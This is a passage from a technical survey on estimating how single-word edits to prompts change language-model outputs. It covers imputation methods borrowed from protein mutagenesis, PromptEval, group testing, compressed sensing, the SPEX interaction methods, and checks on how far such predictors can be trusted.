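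The results were better for proteins that had some measurements of their own. Polunina and colleagues hid part of each of 28 nearly complete maps and trained a separate model on the rest of each map. They computed position averages from the visible scores only. When at least 20% of the scores were visible, VEFill beat all the published methods they compared it with. Accuracy began to level off at about four measured changes per position.

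The choice of those few changes may matter. Training on five amino acids, each typical of a different chemical class, worked about as well as training on a random sample of the same size, but the published comparison shows only the ten proteins on which the random sample worked best. A prompt tester could try something similar by running a deletion, a typo, a synonym and, where one exists, an opposite at each position.

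VEFill's errors were smallest for changes with little effect, which were also the most common. It underestimated the damage from the most harmful changes. It also did badly on changes to proline, an amino acid that bends the chain in an unusual way. Proline is perhaps the closest equivalent in proteins to the word "not", since its effect depends on the structure around it.

### PromptEval

The best-developed use of imputation for language models is PromptEval, from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It aims to measure how accuracy varies between prompt templates without testing every template on every question. A template is the text around a question, such as its instruction, line breaks and punctuation. The results form a grid with one row per template and one column per question, where each cell is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does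 not.

PromptEval relies on item response theory, which educational researchers developed to analyse exams. Template i has a quality θᵢ and question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a right answer is

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

With a template of quality 1, the language model has a 62% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.5 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. With a template of quality 0, the chances are 38% and 12%. These predictions come from adding the effects, as in the additive model, and then passing the sum through a curve that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

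In the basic version, called the Rasch model, each template and each question has its own number. That gives poor estimates when each template has only a few results. PromptEval can instead calculate a template's number, θᵢ, as a weighted sum of covariates that describe the template. The covariates may be simple counts, such as the number of colons or line breaks, or 25 numbers derived from an embedding of the text. Results from one template then also inform the estimates for templates with similar covariates.

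The procedure is:

1. Choose which cells to test. PromptEval repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-tested questions, so that every row and column gets about the same number.
2. Run those cells and fit the weights by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy by combining its real results with the predicted probabilities for the remaining questions.
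4. Sort the estimates to find the median and other quantiles.

In step 3, if λ is the share of questions tested with a template, the estimate is λ times the average real result on those questions plus (1 − λ) times the average prediction on the rest. Suppose a template has been tested on 4 of 100 questions, with three right answers, and the model predicts an average of 0.60 on the other 96. The estimate is 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.606.

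Polo and colleagues prove that the method is consistent, which means that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow. This holds even if the tested share of the grid shrinks towards zero. The theorem has three conditions:

- The covariates stay within a fixed limit.
- Every template has the same number of untested questions, m, and m grows fast enough compared with the number of templates, I. Formally, exp(δm)/I must grow without limit for every δ above zero.
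- The formula for the probabilities is correct, and the fitted weights approach their true values.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it rules out a template that helps with one type of question and hurts with another, just as the additive model rules out the special effect of changing "max" to "min".

The proof also shows why averages are easier to predict than single cells. Even if a predicted probability of 60% is exactly right, the real result is 0 or 1, so the prediction for a single cell is off by 0.6 or 0.4. Over many cells, these differences mostly cancel. With I templates and m untested questions per template, the chance that they shift any template's average by ε or more is at most 2I exp(−2mε²). For 100 templates, about 1,660 untested questions per template keep this error below 5 percentage points for all of them, with 95% confidence.

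The researchers tested PromptEval on three benchmarks, including MMLU, for which they ran 15 open models with 100 templates. PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles across the 100 templates with only as many runs as testing two templates in full would take, or 2% of the grid. It did much better than averaging only the tested cells, though the advantage was smaller with only 20 templates. The estimated median was often accurate after 200 runs per task, but estimates for the best and worst templates usually needed more.

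Most of the models had a gap of around 10 points between the best and worst template within an MMLU subject. The best templates differed between models, so one model's results would be a poor basis for predicting another model's results on untested templates.

When many questions share one instruction, PromptEval could estimate how much each single edit to that instruction lowers accuracy over the whole set of questions. Each edited version of the instruction would be a template, and the covariates would be the position and kind of the edit. Testing 1,800 edits on all 100 questions would take 180,000 runs, but testing each edit on two questions would take only 3,600, or an hour at one run per second. Nobody appears to have tried this. The effects of the few most harmful edits would be the hardest to estimate.

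### Later work on language-model scores

Researchers have since applied imputation to several related grids. *N²* (2025) used PromptEval's MMLU data, with models as rows and subjects as columns. Each cell holds a model's scores on one subject under all 100 templates. The method fills an empty cell using data from models and subjects with similar results, and it could recover the spread of scores when 30% of the cells were missing. It predicts only how widely the scores vary, so the best template need not be the same for every model.

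*CollabEval* (2026) estimates a new model's mean score by running it on a small random selection of prompts and filling in its results on the rest using models already run on all of them. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests MatrixFormer, a general-purpose model for completing tables, on benchmark scores. MatrixFormer is given a model's results on up to 15 benchmarks and predicts its results on the others.

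*ProEval* (2026) also learns from earlier evaluations. Its estimates of average performance can be accurate even when its predictions for single prompts are uncertain. It was less accurate on a benchmark with no earlier results, where it had to rely on similarities between prompts. It beat random sampling there on six of nine datasets with 1% of the benchmark tested.

To find the best or worst prompt, a tester needs more than an accurate average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that with small budgets, the top-ranked prompt often changed from one evaluation to the next. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies prompts that software has tuned and selected for high scores. The top prompt's score is then partly luck, and PromptEval, which assumes a fixed pool of prompts, does not correct for this. If a tester picked the ten worst edits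 in an imputed grid and reported their predicted failure rates, those rates would also be partly luck.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats every prompt as independent. It notes that embeddings could link similar prompts, but that this would require extra assumptions and much more computation.

### How far the comparison with proteins goes

No published study appears to have predicted the untested cells of a full single-edit grid for a language model. Sternfeld and colleagues measured every cell of their grid, and Rauba and colleagues tried only a few replacements for each word and measured all of them. *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models* (2024) borrows the mutagenesis screen from biology but alters blocks of the model's weights, not its prompts. Whether the protein methods would work on prompts is therefore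 a matter of judgement.

The position average is the part most likely to carry over to prompts, because some words in a prompt, like some positions in a protein, tolerate far more changes than others. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) studied prompts written by an algorithm for Pythia-6.9B. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the model's output unchanged, and the average number of such substitutes was about 303, but the last token had almost none. These prompts are mostly gibberish, and the tokens that looked like ordinary language tended to have fewer substitutes, so the figures may be too high for normal prompts.

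Position averages will still miss many flips, because at most sensitive positions in the coding scan, only a few edits caused a flip. If two of the 18 edits to a word cause flips, a perfect position average would predict an 11% flip rate for every edit to that word. This would help a tester decide where to test next, but it would not identify the two edits.

Vocabulary size is a larger obstacle. At a protein position, four tested substitutions are about a fifth of the 19 possible, and most of the remaining amino acids will be chemically similar to one of the four. At a token position, four substitutions are 0.004% of the 99,999 possible. They give a rough estimate of the average effect of substitutions there, but most of the untested tokens will have little in common with any of the four tested. The protein maps above also contain no insertions, which make up half of the single-token edits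 to a prompt.

Similarity is also easier to define for amino acids than for words. An amino acid's size and electric charge are the same in every protein, and evolution has left a record of which swaps living things tolerate. The effect of replacing a word depends on its meaning in the sentence, and most prompts have no history of earlier versions. The model's own activations may be the nearest substitute for this information. In VEFill, learned embeddings and position averages worked better together than separately, so a tester could try adding position averages to the kind of probe that Sternfeld and colleagues trained.

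Imputation is also probably less useful for prompts than for proteins. A map of one human protein can help doctors interpret the genes of many patients for years, while many prompts are used once. Testing all 1,800 edits to a prompt may take only half an hour, so predicting most of them would save little time. Imputation would save much more if a predictor trained on some prompts worked on new ones, but this is like predicting the effects of mutations in an unmeasured protein, the task on which VEFill did worst. Imputation could also be worthwhile for a single important prompt, such as the standing instructions of a widely used assistant, if each test is slow or a person has to judge the output.

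A first experiment could use Sternfeld and colleagues' complete grids, without any new runs of a language model. A researcher could hide 80% of the cells, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual results. Any elaborate method should have to beat the average of the visible results at the same position, which takes almost no computation and did better than ESM-1v's embeddings alone in the protein tests.

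## Recovering many effects from few measurements

If nearly all of the 1,800 edits leave the output unchanged, a tester can use fewer runs by testing several edits together in one prompt. Statisticians call a set of effects sparse when all but a few are zero or close to zero.

### Group testing

Suppose 18 of the 1,800 edits flip the answer. The tester randomly divides the edits into 180 groups of ten, never putting two edits to the same token in one group. The tester then makes all ten edits of each group in a single prompt. If the answer stays the same, the tester assumes that none of the ten flips it alone. If the answer changes, the tester tries each of the ten separately.

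With groups of ten, about 17 groups will contain a flip, so the search takes about 350 runs instead of 1,800. Groups of 50 would take about 750, because two in five would contain a flip and each of those would need 50 more runs. Group testing saves much less when flips are common. With 180 flips, groups of ten would take about 1,350 runs.

The method assumes that the effects of different edits do not cancel out. For example, the answer to "Is 7 greater than 5?" is yes. Changing "greater" to "less" makes the answer no, and so does changing 5 to 9. With both edits, the question becomes "Is 7 less than 9?", and the answer is yes again. A tester who made only the combined edit would wrongly conclude that neither change affects the answer.

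The opposite error is less serious. Ten typos that are harmless separately may together make a prompt hard to read and change the answer. The tester then runs ten extra tests, one for each typo, and finds nothing, but misses no flip. This could happen often, since Romanou and colleagues found pairs of changes that did far more damage together than either alone. Before relying on group tests, a tester could combine edits already known to be harmless and see how often the answer changes.

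### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing uses numerical scores, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and recovers the size of each effect as well as its location. In *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*, Schreiber, Nair and colleagues compare it to pooled medical tests. Each pool contains samples from several people, and each person's sample goes into several pools, so the pattern of results shows who is ill.

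Suppose exactly one of seven edits has an effect. Three runs are enough to find it:

- Run 1 makes edits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Run 2 makes edits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Run 3 makes edits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the score stays the same in run 1 and falls by 2 in runs 2 and 3, the cause must be edit 6, and its effect is −2. Each extra run doubles the number of possible patterns, so ten runs are enough for 1,023 edits.

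When several edits have real effects, their patterns overlap and take more runs to separate. Let x be the list of N unknown effects, and let A be a table with one row per run, containing a 1 for each edit made in that run and a 0 for the others. If effects add up, the measured changes are y = Ax. With fewer runs than edits, many lists x fit the measurements. Among these, compressed sensing chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to have few non-zero entries. If only s effects are non-zero and the tester combines edits at random, this method recovers all s with high probability from a number of runs that grows roughly as s log(N/s).

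The logarithm comes from a counting argument. There are C(N, s) ways to choose which s edits matter, and a yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the right set takes at least log₂ C(N, s) tests. This is somewhat more than s log₂(N/s). For 18 flips among 1,800 edits, the minimum is 142 tests. A numerical score can carry more information than a yes or no, but the number of runs needed by the practical methods that tolerate noise grows in the same way.

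The minimum number of tests grows slowly with N but almost in proportion to s. If only 18 of the 20.1 million token edits caused flips, the minimum would be about 385 tests. If 1% of the edits did, it would be about 1.6 million.

Prompts also fit the assumptions poorly. The effects of separate edits have to add up, as in the additive grid model, but random combinations often change many words at once. A prompt with half its words changed may no longer contain a recognisable question, so its score would be little help in estimating the effects of single edits to the original.

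### A faster scan of genomic networks

The assumptions hold almost exactly in one case from genomics. Biologists use neural networks to predict how a stretch of DNA behaves, and they scan these networks by changing each letter of the DNA sequence, one at a time, to each of the three others. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 such mutations. Schreiber and colleagues built a tool called Yuzu that gives nearly the same results as the full scan with much less computation.

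Yuzu combines the mutated sequences inside the network, one layer at a time:

1. It subtracts the original sequence's values from those of each mutated sequence, which leaves mostly zeros.
2. It adds the differences together in random combinations, called probes.
3. It runs the layer on the probes only, and then solves a set of linear equations to recover the result for every mutation.

This works because one mutation affects only nearby positions in the networks' convolutional layers, and because each convolution is linear, so the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. The differences that can be non-zero are also known in advance, so Yuzu only has to calculate their sizes. It needs just 5 to 10% more probes than there are mutations that can affect one position. If the first layer looks at seven letters at a time, 7 × 3 = 21 mutations can affect each position, so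 Yuzu needs about 23 probes, however long the sequence is.

Yuzu ran single convolutions 95 to 1,487 times as fast as the ordinary scan, with the smallest gain for the widest convolutions. It ran several complete networks more than ten times as fast. Convolutions make up only part of a network, and once a mutation can affect every position, Yuzu has to process the remaining layers in the ordinary way.

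The transformers behind language models have few of these features. Through attention, a changed token can affect every later token within a single layer, and attention is not linear. Schreiber and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend to transformers in which each token attends to only a few others. In an ordinary language model, a tester can still reuse the calculations for all the tokens before an edit, which on average saves about half the work of processing the prompt.

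### How much data a sparse protein needs

Protein scientists have asked how many measurements they need to predict any combination of mutations, not just single ones. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, studied this with compressed sensing. A fitness function gives a property, such as brightness, for every possible sequence. For L positions with q choices at each, there are q^L sequences, and an equal number of coefficients describes the function exactly. Some coefficients belong to single positions and others to interactions between several. If only S of them are non-zero, the number of measurements needed is

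N ≥ C · S · log(q^L),

where C is a constant that has to be estimated.

As a made-up example, suppose C is 2 and S is 40. For ten positions with two choices each, the formula gives about 555 measurements, more than half of the 1,024 possible sequences. For 20 positions, it gives about 1,110 out of more than a million. Sparsity therefore reduces the share of sequences that must be measured far more when sequences are long, provided S stays small.

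The formula assumes noiseless measurements of sequences drawn at random from all possible sequences. A scan of single mutations violates the second assumption, because every sequence in it is one mutation away from the original. If the measurements are noisy, or many coefficients are small rather than exactly zero, the recovered function has some error, but the theory still bounds this error.

To use the formula, a scientist has to know S before measuring anything. Brookes and colleagues estimated it from the molecule's structure by assuming that positions interact when they touch in the folded molecule. This gave accurate estimates of the number of measurements needed for two proteins and one RNA molecule. Prompts have no folded structure, so a tester would have to estimate S from the test results.

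The number of choices per position is a further obstacle. If each position has q options, an interaction between r positions has (q − 1)^r coefficients. That is 361 for a pair of amino acids (q = 20) and about ten billion for a pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Researchers who study interactions in prompts therefore usually allow each word only two states, kept or hidden.

### What single edits cannot reveal

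Suppose a prompt says "Answer in French" at the start and again at the end. Deleting either copy has no effect because the other remains, but deleting both makes the model answer in English. A single-edit scan would show both copies as irrelevant, although together they determine the language.

The interaction between two edits is the effect of making both minus the effects of making each alone. Suppose a model scores 1 for following an instruction and 0 for ignoring it. If it follows the instruction with no edits or with either edit alone, but ignores it with both, the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1.

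With 100 tokens and 18 edits to each, testing every pair of edits to different tokens would take about 1.6 million runs. Group testing finds a pair like the two copies of the instruction only if both happen to fall in the same group. If each copy were one token, and the tester divided the 100 deletions at random into ten groups of ten, this would happen only 9% of the time. Hiding a random half of the words in each run is more effective, since both copies are then missing from about a quarter of the runs.

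### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used masks of this kind to find interactions in texts of up to about 2,000 words. Each run replaces some of the words with a neutral marker. The score f(S) is the model's output when it sees only the set of words S. For n words there are 2ⁿ such sets, and the score for each is

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where the sum runs over every set of words T, including the empty one, and |S∩T| is the number of words in T that the mask keeps. The factor in front of F(T) is a parity function. It equals 1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd. The coefficient F(T) measures how much the score depends on the words in T jointly, and it is an average over all the maskings:

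F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S).

Take "never" and "fails" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress", with made-up scores in which positive numbers mean a favourable review:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 |
| only "never" | −1 |
| only "fails" | −3 |
| neither | 1 |

The coefficient for "never" is (1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1. The coefficients for "fails" and the empty set are both 0, and the coefficient for the pair is (3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. Putting these into the first formula gives back all four scores, including 0 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 for the full review. Without the pair's coefficient, the prediction for "never" alone would be 1 instead of −1, which has the wrong sign.

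A 100-word text has about 10³⁰ coefficients, but if only a few are large, adding those up predicts the score for any masking, tested or not. SPEX finds them in three steps:

1. It runs the model on batches of 256 masks, designed so that all the coefficients collapse into 256 sums. Most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
2. It repeats each batch with certain words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. This changes the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies T, much as the pattern of three runs identified edit 6. An error-correcting code determines which words to switch, so that a few wrong signs do no harm.
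3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the sums again for others.

For texts of 93 to 215 words, the main experiments used three batches in 41 versions each, with 256 runs per version, or 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 runs. Kang and colleagues checked the predictions against the model's scores on 10,000 random maskings of each text. The table shows the average R² for SPEX and for the best method that gives each word or sentence a separate effect and ignores interactions. The model was a small classifier for the film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for the questions.

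| Task | Length | Runs per text | SPEX | No interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 27,648–31,488 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting | 64–127 words | 27,648–31,488 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter, but an R² of 0.51 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. SPEX saves no runs on texts of up to 14 words, because the listed number of runs exceeds the number of possible maskings. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, a simpler model that included every pair of words scored 0.90, almost as high as SPEX's 0.93. SPEX's main advantage is that it can handle texts too long for such a model.

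These figures also do not measure how well SPEX predicts single edits. A random masking hides about half the words. In a 100-word text, only 100 maskings hide exactly one word, a negligible share of all possible maskings, so a predictor could do well on average and still be wrong about all 100.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. When asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The model may have recognised the well-known puzzle from this combination and given the usual answer.

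### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most prompts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a pattern in the coefficients. When a set of words had a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually did too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they removed one word at a time from each set with a large coefficient, and more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

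ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. The trees build up interactions one word at a time, which suits this pattern. A formula then extracts the parity coefficients from the trees, and about 200 coefficients predict the scores almost as well as the full set. The experiments ran the model between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n times for a text of n words, or about 1,300 to 5,300 times for 100 words. On 1,000 random maskings per text, the predictions were about 15 to 25% more accurate than those of a predictor without interactions.

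The repeated instruction fits the pattern, with coefficients of 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each copy and for the pair. Deleting one copy alone has no effect, but each copy still has a nonzero coefficient because the average includes maskings in which the other copy is missing.

The question about 7 and 5 is an exception. If the two states of a word are "original" and "edited", and a yes scores 1, the pair of edits has a coefficient of 0.5 and each edit alone has a coefficient of zero. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did poorly on functions like this, which have a few large interactions and no smaller ones inside them. Two edits that cancel can therefore cause errors in both a group test and ProxySPEX.

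### How stable interactions are

A small change to one part of a prompt can also change how words in the rest of it interact. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured this by masking words in multiple-choice questions under two versions of the surrounding template. Unlike SPEX, it used an expansion in which a set of words contributes only when all of them are present. The largest 3 to 5% of these interactions were enough to reproduce the model's scores closely.

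One question was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model choose a wrong option instead of the right one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

The study counted an interaction as unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and at most 6.8% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% were unstable in the case studies. Interactions between many words were less stable than those between few. Larger models had more stable interactions than smaller ones in the same family, but most of the improvement was in interactions between few words.

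Some of this instability may come from the method. In the basic formula, an interaction between k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores, so small changes in the scores can add up. For six words, 64 independent changes of about 0.1 would typically shift the interaction by 0.8. Kang and colleagues chose parity functions partly because the other expansion can amplify noise in this way. The study changed the template around the masked words and did not combine edits, so it does not show how often two edits that are harmless alone cause a flip together. It does suggest that testers should remeasure interactions after changing the template.

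### From masking to substitution

Results from masking may not carry over to substitutions. Replacing "max" with "min" reverses a programming task, but if a tester only hides "max", the model may infer it from the examples and write the same program, which would make the word look unimportant. Masking can also make a word look too important, because a marker in the middle of a sentence is unusual text and may confuse a model that would have handled a synonym correctly.

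A tester can avoid this problem by choosing one substitute for each word and using "original" and "substituted" as the two states. The formulas stay the same. But testing 100 substitutions one at a time takes only 100 runs, while ProxySPEX takes at least 1,300 at the settings above, so ProxySPEX is worthwhile only if the tester wants to know about combinations. Including all 18 edits per token would give each position 19 states and each pair of positions 18² = 324 coefficients instead of one.

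## When predictions for untested edits can be trusted

A tester can use predictions to estimate how many of the 1,800 edits cause flips, or to decide that a particular edit is safe enough to leave untested. A predictor can be good enough for the estimate and still be useless for the decision.

### An overall rate and a single edit

Suppose 90 of the 1,800 edits, or 5%, flip the answer. A predictor that gives every edit a 5% chance of a flip gets the total right, but the tester can't use it to work out which edits to avoid. Another predictor gives each of the 90 flips a 20% chance and every other edit a 1% chance. This separates the flips from the other edits perfectly, but the predictions add up to only about 35 flips. The tester therefore has to check the total and the individual predictions separately.

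Totals are usually easier because errors in single cells partly cancel out, as in the template estimates by Polo and colleagues.

The accuracy a tester needs also depends on the decision. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted missing benchmark scores with a median error of 4.6 points. With the predictions filled in, 83.8% of all model pairs were in the right order on a typical benchmark, as were 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. Such predictions can help someone choose between two models whose scores are clearly different, but not when the scores are close.

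### How much a correlation of 0.64 helps

In the enzyme map with high vitamin B6, a correlation of 0.64 meant that the predictions explained 41% of the variance. The effect on the size of the errors is smaller. Without a predictor, the best guess for every cell is the overall mean, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the results, σ. With a correlation of r, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction is

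σ√(1 − r²).

If predicted and true failure rates have a correlation of r = 0.64, the typical prediction error is 0.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates. That is only 23% lower than the error from guessing the average rate for every edit. If σ is 0.30, the typical error is 0.23, so an edit with a predicted failure rate of 0.10 could easily have a true rate of 0.30. Halving the error would require a correlation of 0.87.

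Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measurements contain noise. If the noise is independent of the true values, the highest possible correlation is

√(variance of the true values / variance of the measured values).

Suppose 95% of edits cause a failure 2% of the time and the other 5% cause a failure 50% of the time. A predictor that knew these rates exactly would have a correlation of only 0.51 with the results of single runs, and 0.88 with averages of ten runs per edit. So a tester who ran each edit once might reject an excellent predictor.

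Polunina and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 0.68 to 0.99 across 139 protein domains. The correlations of their own predictor, VEFill, ranged from 0.52 to 0.91 and were generally close to the ceilings. They conclude that measurement noise accounts for much of the remaining error. But when they removed the noisiest 10, 20 or 30% of the measurements and retrained the models, the median correlation hardly changed, though it should probably have risen if noise were the main problem.

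Noise explains even less in the enzyme map. Repeats of that experiment correlated with each other at 0.86 or higher, so the ceiling is about 0.93, far above 0.64.

### Catching rare flips

For rare flips, the AUC is more informative than a correlation. An AUC of 0.75 means that the predictor gives a random flip a higher risk score than a random harmless edit 75% of the time. Suppose the tester runs the edits with the highest scores and wants to catch 90% of the flips. If 5% of the edits cause flips, and both groups have normally distributed scores with the same variance, the calculation is as follows:

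1. Set the mean score of harmless edits to 0 and the standard deviation of both groups to 1. An AUC of 0.75 then puts the mean score of flips at 0.954, because AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.
2. To catch 90% of the flips, the cut-off has to be 1.282 below their mean, at −0.328.
3. About 62.8% of the harmless edits also score above −0.328.
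4. The tester must therefore run 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.628 = 0.642, or about 64% of all the edits.

In the running example, 1,156 tests would catch 81 of the 90 flips. Random testing would need 1,620 tests to catch as many, so the predictor saves 464 tests. But the 644 edits left untested would still include nine flips.

The table shows the share of edits the tester has to run for other values of the AUC:

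| AUC | To catch 90% of flips | To catch 99% of flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 64% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 33% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 21% |

The probes in the coding scan had an average AUC of about 0.70. At that level, a tester who wants to catch nearly every flip might as well run all the edits.

The same scores are much more useful for finding some flips quickly. With an AUC of 0.75, the 90 highest-scoring edits would include about 20 flips, compared with four or five among 90 random edits.

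Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. If the predictor scores some flips as completely harmless, as an additive model does with a swap of "max" for "min", finding the last few flips will take even more tests.

### What to hold out

A tester can check a predictor on hidden results, and how hard the check is depends on what the tester hides:

| Held out | What the predictor can still use | What a good result supports |
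|---|---|---|
| Single cells | Other edits to the same word | Filling gaps in a partly tested grid |
| Whole positions | Edits to other words in the prompt | Leaving some words untested |
| Whole prompts | Scans of other prompts | Predicting the grid of a new prompt |
| Whole models | Scans of other models | Predicting how a new model will respond |

Each check is usually harder than the one above it, and passing one is little evidence that a predictor will pass those below. A tester who plans to skip whole words should hold out whole positions, because a predictor that relies on position averages has no average for an untested word.

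Polunina and colleagues compared hiding one change at a time with hiding every change at a position, for two of the proteins that VEFill predicted best. VEFill's errors varied slightly more when the whole position was hidden. In one protein, it predicted several swaps of the amino acid histidine for cysteine well when only that change was hidden, but badly when the whole position was. Both amino acids can hold a zinc ion in place, so these positions may not follow the general pattern. The difference between the two tests could be larger in proteins that VEFill predicts less well.

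New prompts may differ a lot even within one subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's results on some tasks in a domain gave little confidence about its results on others in the same domain. When the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, differences between datasets accounted for 53% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's results, and the rest was within datasets.

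Predicting scores for whole models is harder still. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), several methods estimated a new model's score from its answers to a tenth of the questions and the results of earlier models. When the new models were unlike the earlier ones, averaging the results on a random sample of questions did better than every method except one that corrects its own bias, and that method was not clearly better than the random sample.

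*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports more encouraging results. It predicted the scores of 27 models using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But the median includes the known scores, each with zero error, so it falls as more scores become known, even if the predictions do not improve. For a model with 21 scores, knowing ten would make almost half the errors zero. A tester should report the error only on results that were hidden from the predictor.

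Near-duplicate edits can also make a check too easy. If two edits produce almost the same tokens, a predictor can copy the result of one to the other, so the tester should hide both results or neither. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* merged different settings of the same model for this reason.

Polunina and colleagues looked for a similar problem with related proteins. They kept one protein domain per family, so that no family appeared in both the training and the test data. The error of a simplified VEFill was then 0.265, compared with 0.204 before. This is a 30% increase, though they call it modest. Some of it probably comes from the smaller dataset, which had 127 domains instead of 521.

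### Whether the gaps are random

A predictor can pass these checks and still fail on the empty cells, because the hidden cells all come from edits that the tester was able to run. If the empty cells differ from the measured ones, the checks overestimate or underestimate the predictor's accuracy on the empty cells.

Suppose 100 of the 1,800 edits make the model write until it reaches a time limit, and the tester leaves those cells blank. Imputation will fill most of them with passes because the other edits at the same positions mostly passed, even though all 100 failed. The tester should record a timeout as a separate outcome, and do the same when a commercial service refuses to answer an edited prompt.

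Guided search causes the opposite problem, because the measured cells contain too many flips and the predictor may overestimate the risk elsewhere.

A tester can look for such patterns by training a classifier to predict, from the position and kind of edit, which cells are empty. An AUC well above 0.5 shows that the gaps are not random. An AUC near 0.5 is less informative, since the gaps may still depend on the missing results themselves. The best check is to run a random sample of the empty cells.

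### Simple baselines and a warning from genetics

A low error means little if a much simpler method does equally well. For a response grid, the obvious baselines are the overall mean, the mean of the tested edits at the same position, and the additive model.

Research on genes shows why these comparisons matter. Biologists raise or lower the activity of a gene in living cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several groups have built large neural networks, some trained on data from millions of cells, to predict the response to changes nobody has made yet.

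*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such networks with deliberately simple rules. In one test, the networks learned from 100 changes to single genes and 62 changes to pairs of genes, then predicted the effects of changing 62 other pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error than a rule that adds the effects of the two single changes. None was better at finding interactions between genes than a rule that always predicts no change. In another test, the networks predicted the effects of changing genes that were missing from the training data. None consistently did better than a rule that always predicts the mean response in the training data.

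One problem was that the predictions varied too little. For most genes, three of the networks predicted nearly the same activity whatever the biologists had changed, like a predictor that gives every edit a 5% risk. A tester can check for this by comparing the spread of the predictions with that of the measured results. Some shrinkage is normal, because the best straight-line predictions have r times the spread of the results, where r is the correlation between predictions and results. But if r were 0.64 and the predictions had only a tenth of the spread, they would understate the large effects that the tester most wants to find.

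A linear model trained on gene changes in a different type of cell consistently beat the other methods. Training on data from cells without such changes helped only a little. By analogy, scans of other prompts may be more useful for training a predictor than general text embeddings. The comparison used four datasets, all from cancer cells, so its results may not apply to every kind of cell.

Other comparisons had similar results. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks where the large networks do better on some measures, and considers the question open.

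Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, looked for the cause in one family of networks. They measured accuracy as the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and observed responses. The table shows averages over four cell types. "Unfamiliar" changes are those whose observed response was unlike any in the training data.

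| Predictor | All held-out changes | Unfamiliar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of the network | 0.34–0.44 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.37–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Mean training response | 0.26 | 0.07 |

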